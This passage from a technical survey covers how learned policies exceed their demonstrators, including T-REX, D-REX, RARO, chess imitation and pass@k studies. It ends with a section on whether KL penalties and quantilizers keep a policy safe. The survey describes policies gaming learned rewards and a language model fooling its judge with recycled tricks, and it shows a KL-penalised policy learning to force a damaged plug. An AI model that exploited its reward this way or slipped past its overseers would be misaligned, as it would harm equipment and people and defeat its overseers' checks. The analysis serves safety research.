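RILe beat plain GAIL on every task. However, the stronger classifier improved GAIL's average slightly more than the trainer did, and using both did not raise the average further. None of the methods reached the expert's score, as expected when the reward is based on resemblance to the expert.

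RILe's advantage was clearest when the demonstrations were faulty. When heavy noise was added to the expert's actions, RILe's score on a standard simulated humanoid fell from 5,928 to 5,154, while GAIL's fell from 5,709 to 902. Adding expert data to the agents' stored experience made RILe learn faster but lowered its final score. Training can become unstable because the student's reward keeps changing. Freezing the trainer helps, but the reward then stops adapting.

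### What a ranking adds

If someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, the recordings also show which way improvement lies. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, *T-REX*, trains a network to give each situation s a reward r(s), so that better demonstrations have higher totals. For every pair in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the loss is

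L = −log [ exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j)) ]

where R is the sum of r(s) over a demonstration. The fraction is the probability that the learned reward assigns to the correct ranking. An all-zero reward gives every pair a probability of one half, so a single ranked pair is enough to make it a poor answer.

Suppose three recorded attempts got the plug 2, 4 and 6 mm into a socket 10 mm deep, and a person ranked them in that order. Let the learned total reward be w times the final depth in millimetres. For two attempts 2 mm apart, the loss is log(1 + e^(−2w)), which falls from 0.69 at w = 0 to 0.13 at w = 1, so training increases w. The learned reward is 6w for the best recording and 10w for a fully inserted plug, so a policy trained on it will try to push the plug all the way in, although nobody demonstrated that. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could have produced a reward that peaks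 at 6 mm.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 recordings of a program playing at different points early in its training, ranked by true score. The reward network learned from short clips of these recordings with the score and the number of lives hidden. A new policy then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames. GAIL instead received ten demonstrations from the program that had produced the best recording.

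| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. These were strong results for 2019, though the demonstrators were poor players and each figure comes from the best of three training runs. When novice humans provided the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

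T-REX can work with an imperfect ranking. Brown and colleagues also asked paid online workers to compare recordings in pairs, and their labels were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated robot tasks, ranking the recordings by when the demonstrator made them during its own training was mostly enough, on the assumption that later attempts were better.

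### Ranking by adding noise

A person may not have time to rank recordings, or the recordings may all be about equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces *D-REX*, a method that produces the ranking automatically. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with increasing noise, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. For Atari games, the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks the runs from noisiest to least noisy and passes them to T-REX.

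If the plug goes less far into the socket as the noise increases, the learned reward will rise with depth. Features unrelated to the noise level, such as the colour of the table, should have little influence on it. The reward may then keep rising past the depth the noise-free clone reached.

D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, seven of which were Atari games. On Breakout, it scored 95 points, while the best demonstration scored 59. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 973, while the best demonstration scored 188. But on Pong it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14.

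In the same experiments, GAIL scored 2,700 on another simulated robot, Hopper, more than twice the score of the best demonstration and also more than D-REX. This is surprising because GAIL isn't rewarded for outperforming the expert, but a learner that imitates the expert imperfectly can still end up with a better policy by chance.

The noise method assumes that more noise means worse performance. Brown and colleagues confirmed this on average in their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may not hold in more complex tasks. A cloned arm that keeps pressing a wedged plug against the rim, for example, might do better with a little noise, because a random movement could free the plug. D-REX would then rank the better attempts below the worse ones.

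### Demonstrators limited by their controls

Sometimes the expert knows what to do but can't make the robot do it well. For example, a joystick may control only one direction of movement at a time, so the demonstrations consist of slow, separate movements that the robot could combine. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) infer a reward that ignores the demonstrator's actions and measures only progress towards the goal.

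Their method, LfCD-GRIP, builds on an earlier one that trains a network f(s) to estimate how close a situation is to the goal. In a demonstration that ends at step T, the target for step t is δ^(T − t), where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.98, a situation 100 steps from the goal has a closeness of 0.13, and one 20 steps away has a closeness of 0.67. The reward for a step is the increase in closeness:

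r = f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ)

The earlier method trains f towards zero in every situation the learner reaches by itself. A shortcut through unfamiliar positions then looks like lost progress, even if it leads straight to the goal.

LfCD-GRIP fills in these positions. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats the estimate as reliable if the outputs vary no more than they do for demonstrated situations. It then finds stretches of the learner's attempts that begin and end in situations with reliable estimates. Suppose the arm moves in four steps from a situation 100 demonstrator steps from the goal to one 20 steps away. The method assigns distances of 80, 60 and 40 to the three situations in between, so their closeness rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.45. The learner now earns a reward at each step of the shortcut. Early in training, the method ignores most of these filled-in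 values because the estimates they depend on may still be poor.

On a grid where the expert could move only along rows and columns, LfCD-GRIP was the only method tested that found the diagonal route. In a simulated maze where the expert could use only a tenth of the normal acceleration, LfCD-GRIP reached the goal every time, always using accelerations outside the expert's range. It took 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the earlier method, so measuring progress without reference to actions accounted for much of the benefit in that task.

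The team also trained a policy in simulation for a real robot arm that picks up and places an object. The demonstrations were recorded with a joystick that controlled one direction at a time. An imitator moved in the same slow way as the demonstrator and took 100 seconds. The LfCD-GRIP policy took 12 seconds, about eight times as fast, although Li and colleagues report a tenfold speedup.

The method needs a task with a clear end state, and it assumes that the demonstrator was slow only because of the controls. But Li and colleagues note that people often restrict a robot's speed during demonstrations for safety. A reward based only on progress encourages the policy to exceed that speed, so any safety requirement would have to be imposed separately.

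### Learning to reason without an answer checker

Language models pose a related problem. Verifiable rewards work for mathematics and programming, but no automatic check can grade an essay. There are many good essays to learn from, but they usually leave out the reasoning behind them, so cloning them does not teach a model how to reason its way to an answer.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) adapted adversarial imitation to this problem. In its method, *RARO*, a language model reasons about a question and writes an answer. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as a judge, which the paper calls a critic. The judge compares that answer with the expert's and reasons about which is which before deciding. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the answering model receives 1 if the judge picks its answer instead.

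The judge can also declare a tie, which earns both sides a partial reward. Without this option, the judge would have to guess once the two kinds of answer were equally good, and its random verdicts would make training unstable. If a tie earns the judge 0.55, one of the values the team tried, declaring a tie is better than guessing, which earns 0.5 on average. The judge does better to pick an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%.

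The table gives the main results for each task. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for the number puzzle, which involves combining four numbers to make 24, and 7 billion for the other two tasks. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training method | Number puzzle | Mathematics | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
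| Cloning expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On the number puzzle, RARO performed almost as well as training with a checker. The model learned to try a combination and go back if the result was too high, although the demonstrations contained no such search. The gap was larger in mathematics, probably because judging a mathematical solution can be as hard as finding one.

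These are gains over cloning and do not show that the model outperformed its expert. GPT-5 still preferred the expert's poem most of the time. The training method also does not reward the model for surpassing the expert. If the model's answers became recognizably better than the expert's, the judge could still earn its reward by learning to pick the worse answer.

### Trusting the reward too far

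A learned reward is fitted to a limited set of recordings, but the policy trained on it will reach situations that the recordings don't cover. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the reward rates highly, including situations that it overrates. In the example of the half-inserted plugs, suppose that the arm also pressed harder in the better attempts, with forces of 1, 2 and 3 newtons. A reward of 1 per millimetre and a reward of 2 per newton would then fit the ranking equally well. A policy trained on the second would press as hard as it could, and its learned reward would keep rising while it bent the pins. That reward could be ruled out by adding a recording, ranked last, in which the arm pressed with 6 newtons and the plug never entered. Recordings of bad attempts are therefore useful, but they can only rule out the mistakes they include.

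In the Atari game Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear winner, so the policy beat the demonstrations while pursuing the wrong goal. In Hero, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the policy scored nothing. The reward for Q*bert was also a poor predictor, but the policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. Its huge score owes more to luck than to a correct reading of the demonstrator's aims. D-REX also got a very high score in Q*bert, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

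D-REX comes with a condition that guarantees a policy better than the demonstrations:

J(π*) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

The left-hand side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step requires a shortfall of more than 0.2. If the highest possible return is 1, an error of 0.01 makes the condition impossible to meet. The guarantee therefore needs an accurate reward even in situations that no recording contains, where the error can't be measured from the recordings. A policy can still beat its demonstrator when the condition fails, as the Atari scores show.

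T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before the policy starts to train, and *Imitating the Imperfect* criticizes them for this because the policy may then reach situations absent from the demonstrations. GAIL and RARO keep retraining the classifier or judge on the learner's latest behaviour, so they can correct a reward that the learner has begun to exploit, but they also pull the learner back towards the expert. Retraining does not fully prevent exploitation. Cai and colleagues found that their model cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the judge could no longer detect them, so they now take half of the judge's training examples from all earlier answers. Without this stored history, accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

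LfCD-GRIP's confidence test is another precaution, but its repeated estimates come from a single network and can all be wrong in the same way. Yu and colleagues instead use errors outside the demonstrations as the reward. They train a network to predict the next frame of a game, using a recording that ends when the player first loses a life, and reward the learner wherever the prediction is wrong. The learner therefore seeks out unfamiliar situations, and it scored up to five times as much as the demonstration. This probably works because progress in these games tends to reveal new screens, but a robot with the same reward might earn just as much by dropping things.

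Researchers could detect the failures in Atari because they had hidden the games' true score only during training. That check is unavailable when the inferred reward is the only one people have. Cai and colleagues had to use GPT-5 to grade the poems, so the reported improvement is only as reliable as GPT-5's judgement of poetry.

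## Where performance beyond the expert comes from

A policy can outperform its demonstrators for several unrelated reasons. If it imitates many people, their separate mistakes can cancel out. Training on reward can make it regularly choose a good move that the demonstrators made only occasionally, and practice can lead it to a move that no demonstration contains. These kinds of gain have different limits, and a test score alone doesn't show which kind a policy has made.

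### Cancelling errors

Suppose three experts must choose between sliding and pushing the plug. Each picks the right action in 70% of situations, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of situations, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single expert. With eleven such experts, it would be right 92% of the time. But if the experts all make mistakes in the same situations, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many vote.

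Behaviour cloning collects these votes automatically. Where two experts slide the plug and the third pushes it, a well-trained imitator gives sliding a probability of 2/3. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, its average score is the average of the experts' scores. If it always takes the most probable action, it follows the majority and slides the plug every time.

A setting called the *temperature*, τ, moves a policy between these two ways of choosing. A common version is

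π_τ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.1, odds of 2 to 1 in favour of sliding become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator of an equal mixture of experts cannot beat the best of them at τ = 1. It can at a low enough temperature, provided that always taking the most probable action earns more reward than the best expert. A low temperature also lets an imitator beat a single expert whose mistakes are random slips, because the right action is still the expert's most common one.

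One test of this used human chess games from the website Lichess. Networks learned to continue the written record of a game without seeing the board or being told the rules. Each network trained only on games by players rated below a certain cap. With the temperature close to zero, the networks with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. A third network, with a cap of 1,500, did not exceed it.

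Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the network with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder in different places. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy player rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2,000. In common positions, the moves in the 1,500 data did vary less, which left less disagreement to average out.

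Chess ratings depend on the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, cite another network rated 2,895 against people online but 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. Zhang and colleagues' networks played a chess program, while the players in their data had earned their ratings against people. The team reduced this problem by first estimating the program's rating on Lichess. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable because the opponents were the same. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that the networks find solutions a human expert could not devise.

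Experts' errors can cancel even when each expert is usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On each question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 split their votes among different wrong answers. With 50 possible wrong answers, for example, each would get fewer than two votes on average. If there were only one possible wrong answer, it would get about 80 votes and beat the right one.

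People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and voting then fails. The data can still favour the truth if people mostly talk about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is that expert's share of the data about it. The expert who knows more about a question must therefore tend to supply more of the data on it. The team tested this with experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about their own subjects. With enough such experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect. A robotics team could aim for the same effect by having its best operator at insertion record most of the insertions.

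The models could also combine facts from different experts into one that no single expert knew. One expert might know which country a city is in, and another that country's currency. When asked directly for a combined fact like the city's currency, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing a common answer of the right type. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact first, because at least one expert had known each step.

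### Making rare successes common

A vote promotes what most demonstrators do. Reward depends on results, so it can also promote something that they rarely do. For language models, researchers often study this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

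Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.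 Another trained model lost an initial lead of nearly 30 points as the number of attempts increased.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one sound line of reasoning in five of the six cases they could judge for the starting model, and in four of six for the trained model. Further analysis suggested that the starting model could already produce the trained model's solutions. They conclude that current reward training works within limits set by the starting model, but that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend those limits.

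Much depends on what counts as already being able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a proof, as would random typing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number. But someone who gets 256 answers still has to find the right one, and outside mathematics and programming there may be no automatic way to check. For that person, a rise in the success rate of a single attempt from 1% to 90% is a large gain, even if pass@256 barely changes.

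In chess, researchers can see more precisely which rare successes training can make more common, because they can read off the probability that the starting policy gives to every legal move. Miłosz and colleagues started with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The network imitates the results of a search through possible continuations but can pick a move without searching. They trained it by self-play for 2,000 updates, or about two million moves, with a penalty for departing from the original network. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The table covers the 6,840 positions in which the original network had chosen a wrong move. Ranges in the table reflect slightly different results from two versions of the penalty.

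| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Share corrected by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Over 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Self-play mostly corrected errors where the network had already ranked the right move highly. It corrected 29% of the errors where the right move had been the network's second choice, and none of the 186 where it had been the sixth choice or lower. This was a short run with a penalty that discouraged large changes, so it does not establish a general limit on self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and went much further, but it used search and played far more games.

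The same experiments show how reward training can lose rare successes. Before reward training, about 22,000 different openings, counting the first two moves by each side, accounted for 95% of the network's play. After self-play without any penalty, a single opening accounted for 99.9%. A policy this narrow rarely tries alternatives, so it is unlikely to discover that one of them is better.

The direction of the KL penalty affects how much of the imitator's variety the new policy keeps. Suppose the imitator slides the plug half the time and pushes it half the time, and the new policy always slides. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is only log 2, or 0.69. The reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is infinite, so a policy trained with it has to keep some probability on everything the imitator did. On the hardest chess puzzles, the original network gave the full solution a probability of 0.20 on average (a geometric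 mean, which falls sharply if any solution's probability is close to zero). Training with the usual penalty reduced this to 0.18, and training with the reverse penalty raised it to 0.24. The two resulting networks did not differ measurably in playing strength.

Other researchers dispute that reward training is limited to what the starting model can already do. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small language model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of problems, and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer one. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and pass@k improved little or not at all on some mathematics tests where that model was already strong.

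*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) offers another reply, about combining skills. It first taught a model invented text operations one at a time, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model also got better at longer sequences, which it had not practised. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. As with the facts in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, the model already had the parts, but here reward taught it to combine them.

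Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary reward training with their own method in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings. The new method first identifies problems that the model solves rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. It then trains the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, and finally on reward. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the starting models.

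The paper's title credits reinforcement learning with this gain, but every round also added expert solutions. The result therefore fits the view that demonstrations supply new abilities and reward makes them reliable. If so, very few demonstrations may be enough when they are of problems slightly too hard for the model.

### Finding what nobody demonstrated

The robot that learned to wiggle an Ethernet connector into its port had no demonstration of wiggling. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) reports a similar discovery in a simulated task, moving a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations, the robot gripped the can, lifted it and put it down next to the pot. When trained with a reward for success alone, the policy learned to push the can there instead.

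The policy could learn this because the reward depended only on where the can ended up. A copying loss would have penalised the push for departing from the expert. The first useful push may have been a failed grasp that happened to nudge the can the right way. The demonstrations of that task contained no pushing, but the underlying vision-language-action model had also been trained on many other robot recordings, some of which may have included it. *SimpleVLA-RL* also found that reward training did not help when the starting policy never succeeded at a task.

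A learner can also outperform its expert while it is still using the expert's data. In *implicit imitation*, the learner sees which situations the expert passed through, but not the actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner infer the missing actions from its own experience of what each action does. It then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses,

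L = Φ · L_expert + (1 − Φ) · L_own

where L_expert comes from the expert's steps and L_own from the learner's. The weight Φ depends partly on how much better the critic rates the expert's action than the learner's own:

σ(β[Q(s, a_expert) − Q(s, a_own)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With β = 10, the result is 0.95 if the expert's action is rated 0.3 higher and 0.05 if it is rated 0.3 lower. This works like a gradual Q-filter. The method also reduces Φ when the learner has too little experience for the ratings or the inferred action to be reliable.

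In a simplified version of Space Invaders, the expert scored 95. The learner scored 115 with 15,000 recorded steps from the expert, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. Φ rose early in training and had fallen almost to zero by the end, when the learner relied on its own experience. Two methods that only imitated the expert came close to its score but did not beat it. However, the expert was easy to beat because the recordings came from programs whose training the team had stopped early, at a level that ordinary reward training could exceed. Even so, in four of five games, the learner scored 24% to 130% more than one without the recordings.

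A variant of the method handles cases where the learner cannot make the expert's moves. In one simulated maze, the expert pushed a ball horizontally or vertically, while the learner could push it only diagonally. The learner searched its own experience for short sequences of moves that would rejoin the expert's route further along, so its route came largely from the expert even though every push was new. It reached a score of 0.95 after 211,000 steps, whereas a learner without demonstrations needed about 300,000 steps to reach 0.83.

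AI solutions to open mathematical problems, such as those in *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) from the research organisation Epoch AI, could be much more impressive examples of new behaviour. If nobody had solved a problem before, no demonstration can have contained its full solution. But the AI developers have not published how they trained their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from reward, from combining known methods or from making very many attempts.

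### Performance in unfamiliar situations

A policy may outperform its expert in the situations it practised and still fail when something changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means further training on correct answers, prepare a model for such changes.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate city streets. The instructions used compass directions in training and terms such as "left" and "right" in the test. Reward training improved performance under both the old and new rules, whereas supervised training improved it under the old rules but made it worse under the new ones.

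The reward-trained models also had some supervised training, because the starting model could not reliably answer in the required format. The experiment therefore compares adding reward training with adding more supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that the wording of the training examples caused much of the failure. If every example states the same rule, a model can ignore the instructions and still give the right answer. When the researchers varied the instructions and included worked reasoning, supervised training matched or beat reward training in their tests.

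*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) ran a similar comparison on a vision-language-action model in simulated pick-and-place tasks. Reward training was better than further imitation at handling unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar instructions, and changes in where the robot and the objects started. The two methods did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed. This fits the idea that practice mainly teaches a policy to recover from more of the situations it can get into, since a change in appearance does not require new movements.

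Miłosz and colleagues compared supervised training with self-play in chess. Supervised training on puzzle solutions raised the network's accuracy on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, about three times the gain from self-play. But the network's rating in complete games fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. Self-play with either KL penalty kept the rating at or slightly above its original level. The difference may not be due to the training method alone, because the supervised network trained only on puzzles, whereas self-play also covers the quieter positions that make up most of a game. Copying good moves from whole games might have lowered the rating less.

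Imitators can sometimes generalise well. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network in much the same way as a language model and tested it in positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves, and it found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. Zhang and Deng (2026) are therefore too strong when they write, in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, that a policy trained end to end has nothing to copy when a scene falls outside its training data, such as when a robot faces an unfamiliar drawer. The drawer is a harder case than chess because the right grip depends much more on the particular handle, whereas a network that has learned how a bishop moves can apply that rule in any position.

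### What the demonstrations have to cover

*Coverage* is the extent to which the demonstrations contain the situations and actions a better policy would need. It largely determines which kind of improvement is possible. Suppose the plug is touching the rim, and the imitator slides it 60% of the time, pushes it 39%, twists it 1% and never wiggles it.

If sliding works best, copying is enough, because at a low temperature the imitator will always slide. If twisting works best, a low temperature makes the policy worse because it removes the twists. A learner that practises with reward will try a twist about once in 100 attempts and can learn to do it more often. If wiggling works best, neither a low temperature nor practice with reward helps until something else makes the arm wiggle, such as a human correction, random noise added to the movements or a new demonstration.

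Good coverage of each step does not guarantee good coverage of the whole task. If a task needs three actions in a row and the imitator takes each one 1% of the time, it produces a complete solution about once in a million attempts. Starting from the middle of a demonstration avoids this problem, as do Cai and colleagues' teacher solutions, which make a complete solution likely enough for the model to produce one by itself.

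Coverage also changes during training, which may explain why some reward-trained policies stay close to their starting point while others move far from it. Suppose the arm must slide the plug 6 mm to the right. The imitator's movements average 0 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so it moves the plug that far about once in a billion attempts. But if moving 1 mm earns slightly more reward than staying still, training shifts the average to 1 mm. Movements of 2 mm are now common, and if they earn even more reward, the average keeps shifting. Once it reaches 5 mm, about one attempt in six goes 6 mm or further.

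If no movement shorter than 6 mm earns extra reward, the average never starts to shift. Chess puzzles are closer to this second case, because often only one move wins and no series of slightly better moves leads up to it. So are hard mathematics problems where only the final answer is rewarded. Easier problems can provide the missing stages if they teach the model steps that the harder problem also needs.

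## Does staying close to the demonstrator keep a policy safe?

Once a policy outperforms its demonstrator, people may no longer be able to judge each of its actions. One proposed safeguard that doesn't require such judgments is to keep the policy close to a trusted person's behaviour. If that person would never take a dangerous action, a policy that stays close enough should not take it either, even if nobody understands how the network works. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes this as an unusually simple and robust way to rule out catastrophes, but argues that it has a serious flaw.

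A KL penalty for diverging from the imitator is the usual way to keep a policy close to the demonstrator, and it also stopped Baker and colleagues' Minecraft policy from forgetting its skills. It is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because some large departures from the imitator incur only a small penalty.

### What the KL penalty permits

Training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

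E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π₀ is the imitator and β sets the price of departing from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the quantity

R(a) − β(log[π(a) / π₀(a)] + 1)

must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the formula that RECAP resembles, with the reward in place of the advantage:

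π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R(a) / β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each action keeps its probability under the imitator, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the imitator as the initial belief and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the socket is damaged and the plug will go in only if the arm forces it, which bends a pin. A person would stop and report the fault, and the imitator forces the plug with probability 0.001. The reward is 1 if the plug ends up in the socket and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, the factor for forcing is exp(10), or about 22,026, so forcing gets a weight of 22.0. The other actions together keep their weight of 0.999. The trained policy therefore forces the plug with probability 22.0 / 23.0, or about 96%.

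The penalty doesn't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare the action was. If the imitator takes an action with probability p, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of log(1/p) from the imitator, which is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand action and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million action. In the example, the policy's divergence is 6.4, so it loses 0.64 to the penalty and gains 0.96 in reward.

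Raising the penalty β from 0.2 to 1 would reduce how often the policy forces the plug from 13% of the time to about 0.3%. But the formula treats useful and harmful discoveries alike, so a β that suppresses forcing the plug also suppresses a useful new movement that the imitator makes equally rarely. The policy still can't take actions to which the imitator gives zero probability, but neural networks almost never give exactly zero.

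### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits each action directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) starts with a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Actions in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen.

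No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and the expected harm cannot exceed 1/q times that distribution's. The limit is 10 times if the quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. This holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harms are. With q = 0.1, the probability of forcing the plug rises from 0.1% to 1%, whereas the KL penalty let it rise to 96%.

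Some individual actions may also be unsafe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but searching for the most extreme one might turn up the rotten one.

The cap also limits good actions. If the imitator wiggles a connector once in 1,000 attempts and wiggling works best, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will wiggle it only 1% of the time. To wiggle it every time, the quantilizer needs q = 0.001, and the bound then allows up to 1,000 times the imitator's harm. *Embedded Agency* argues that lowering q will seem to keep improving performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also points out that the trusted distribution has no obvious source.

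Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly at repeated decisions, partly because the caps multiply. With q = 0.1, three successive choices can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely, and a plug attempt has up to 190 steps. A useful guarantee would require a cap on whole attempts instead of single movements.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

So far, the imitator has stood in for the trusted person. But an imitator can give an action a small probability either because the person occasionally takes it or because the data is too limited to rule it out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can undermine the KL penalty.

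A policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the person, while the policy's KL divergence from the person is infinite. Suppose the person never forces a plug into a damaged socket. Training the imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and a leftover probability of 0.001 for forcing the plug adds only about 0.001 to it. But KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite for any policy that ever forces the plug, because the person never does.

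Cohen and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, more demonstrations help very little. Their imitator considers every computer program that might have produced the person's actions. It gives each n-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simple explanations, and then reduces the weight of programs that predict the recorded actions badly. No real computer can run this method in full, but it represents an extremely careful learner that rules out no program in advance.

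The proof starts from any program that predicts the person well. It adds an instruction to that program: once some event E has happened, choose actions that earn a high reward. If E has never happened, the longer program has made exactly the same predictions as the original, so the data cannot count against it. Its weight is lower only because of the added instruction. If that instruction takes Δ bits, the imitator must give reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least about 2^(−Δ) once E occurs, even if the person would never behave that way. A policy can then switch to that behaviour at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence, where

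Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

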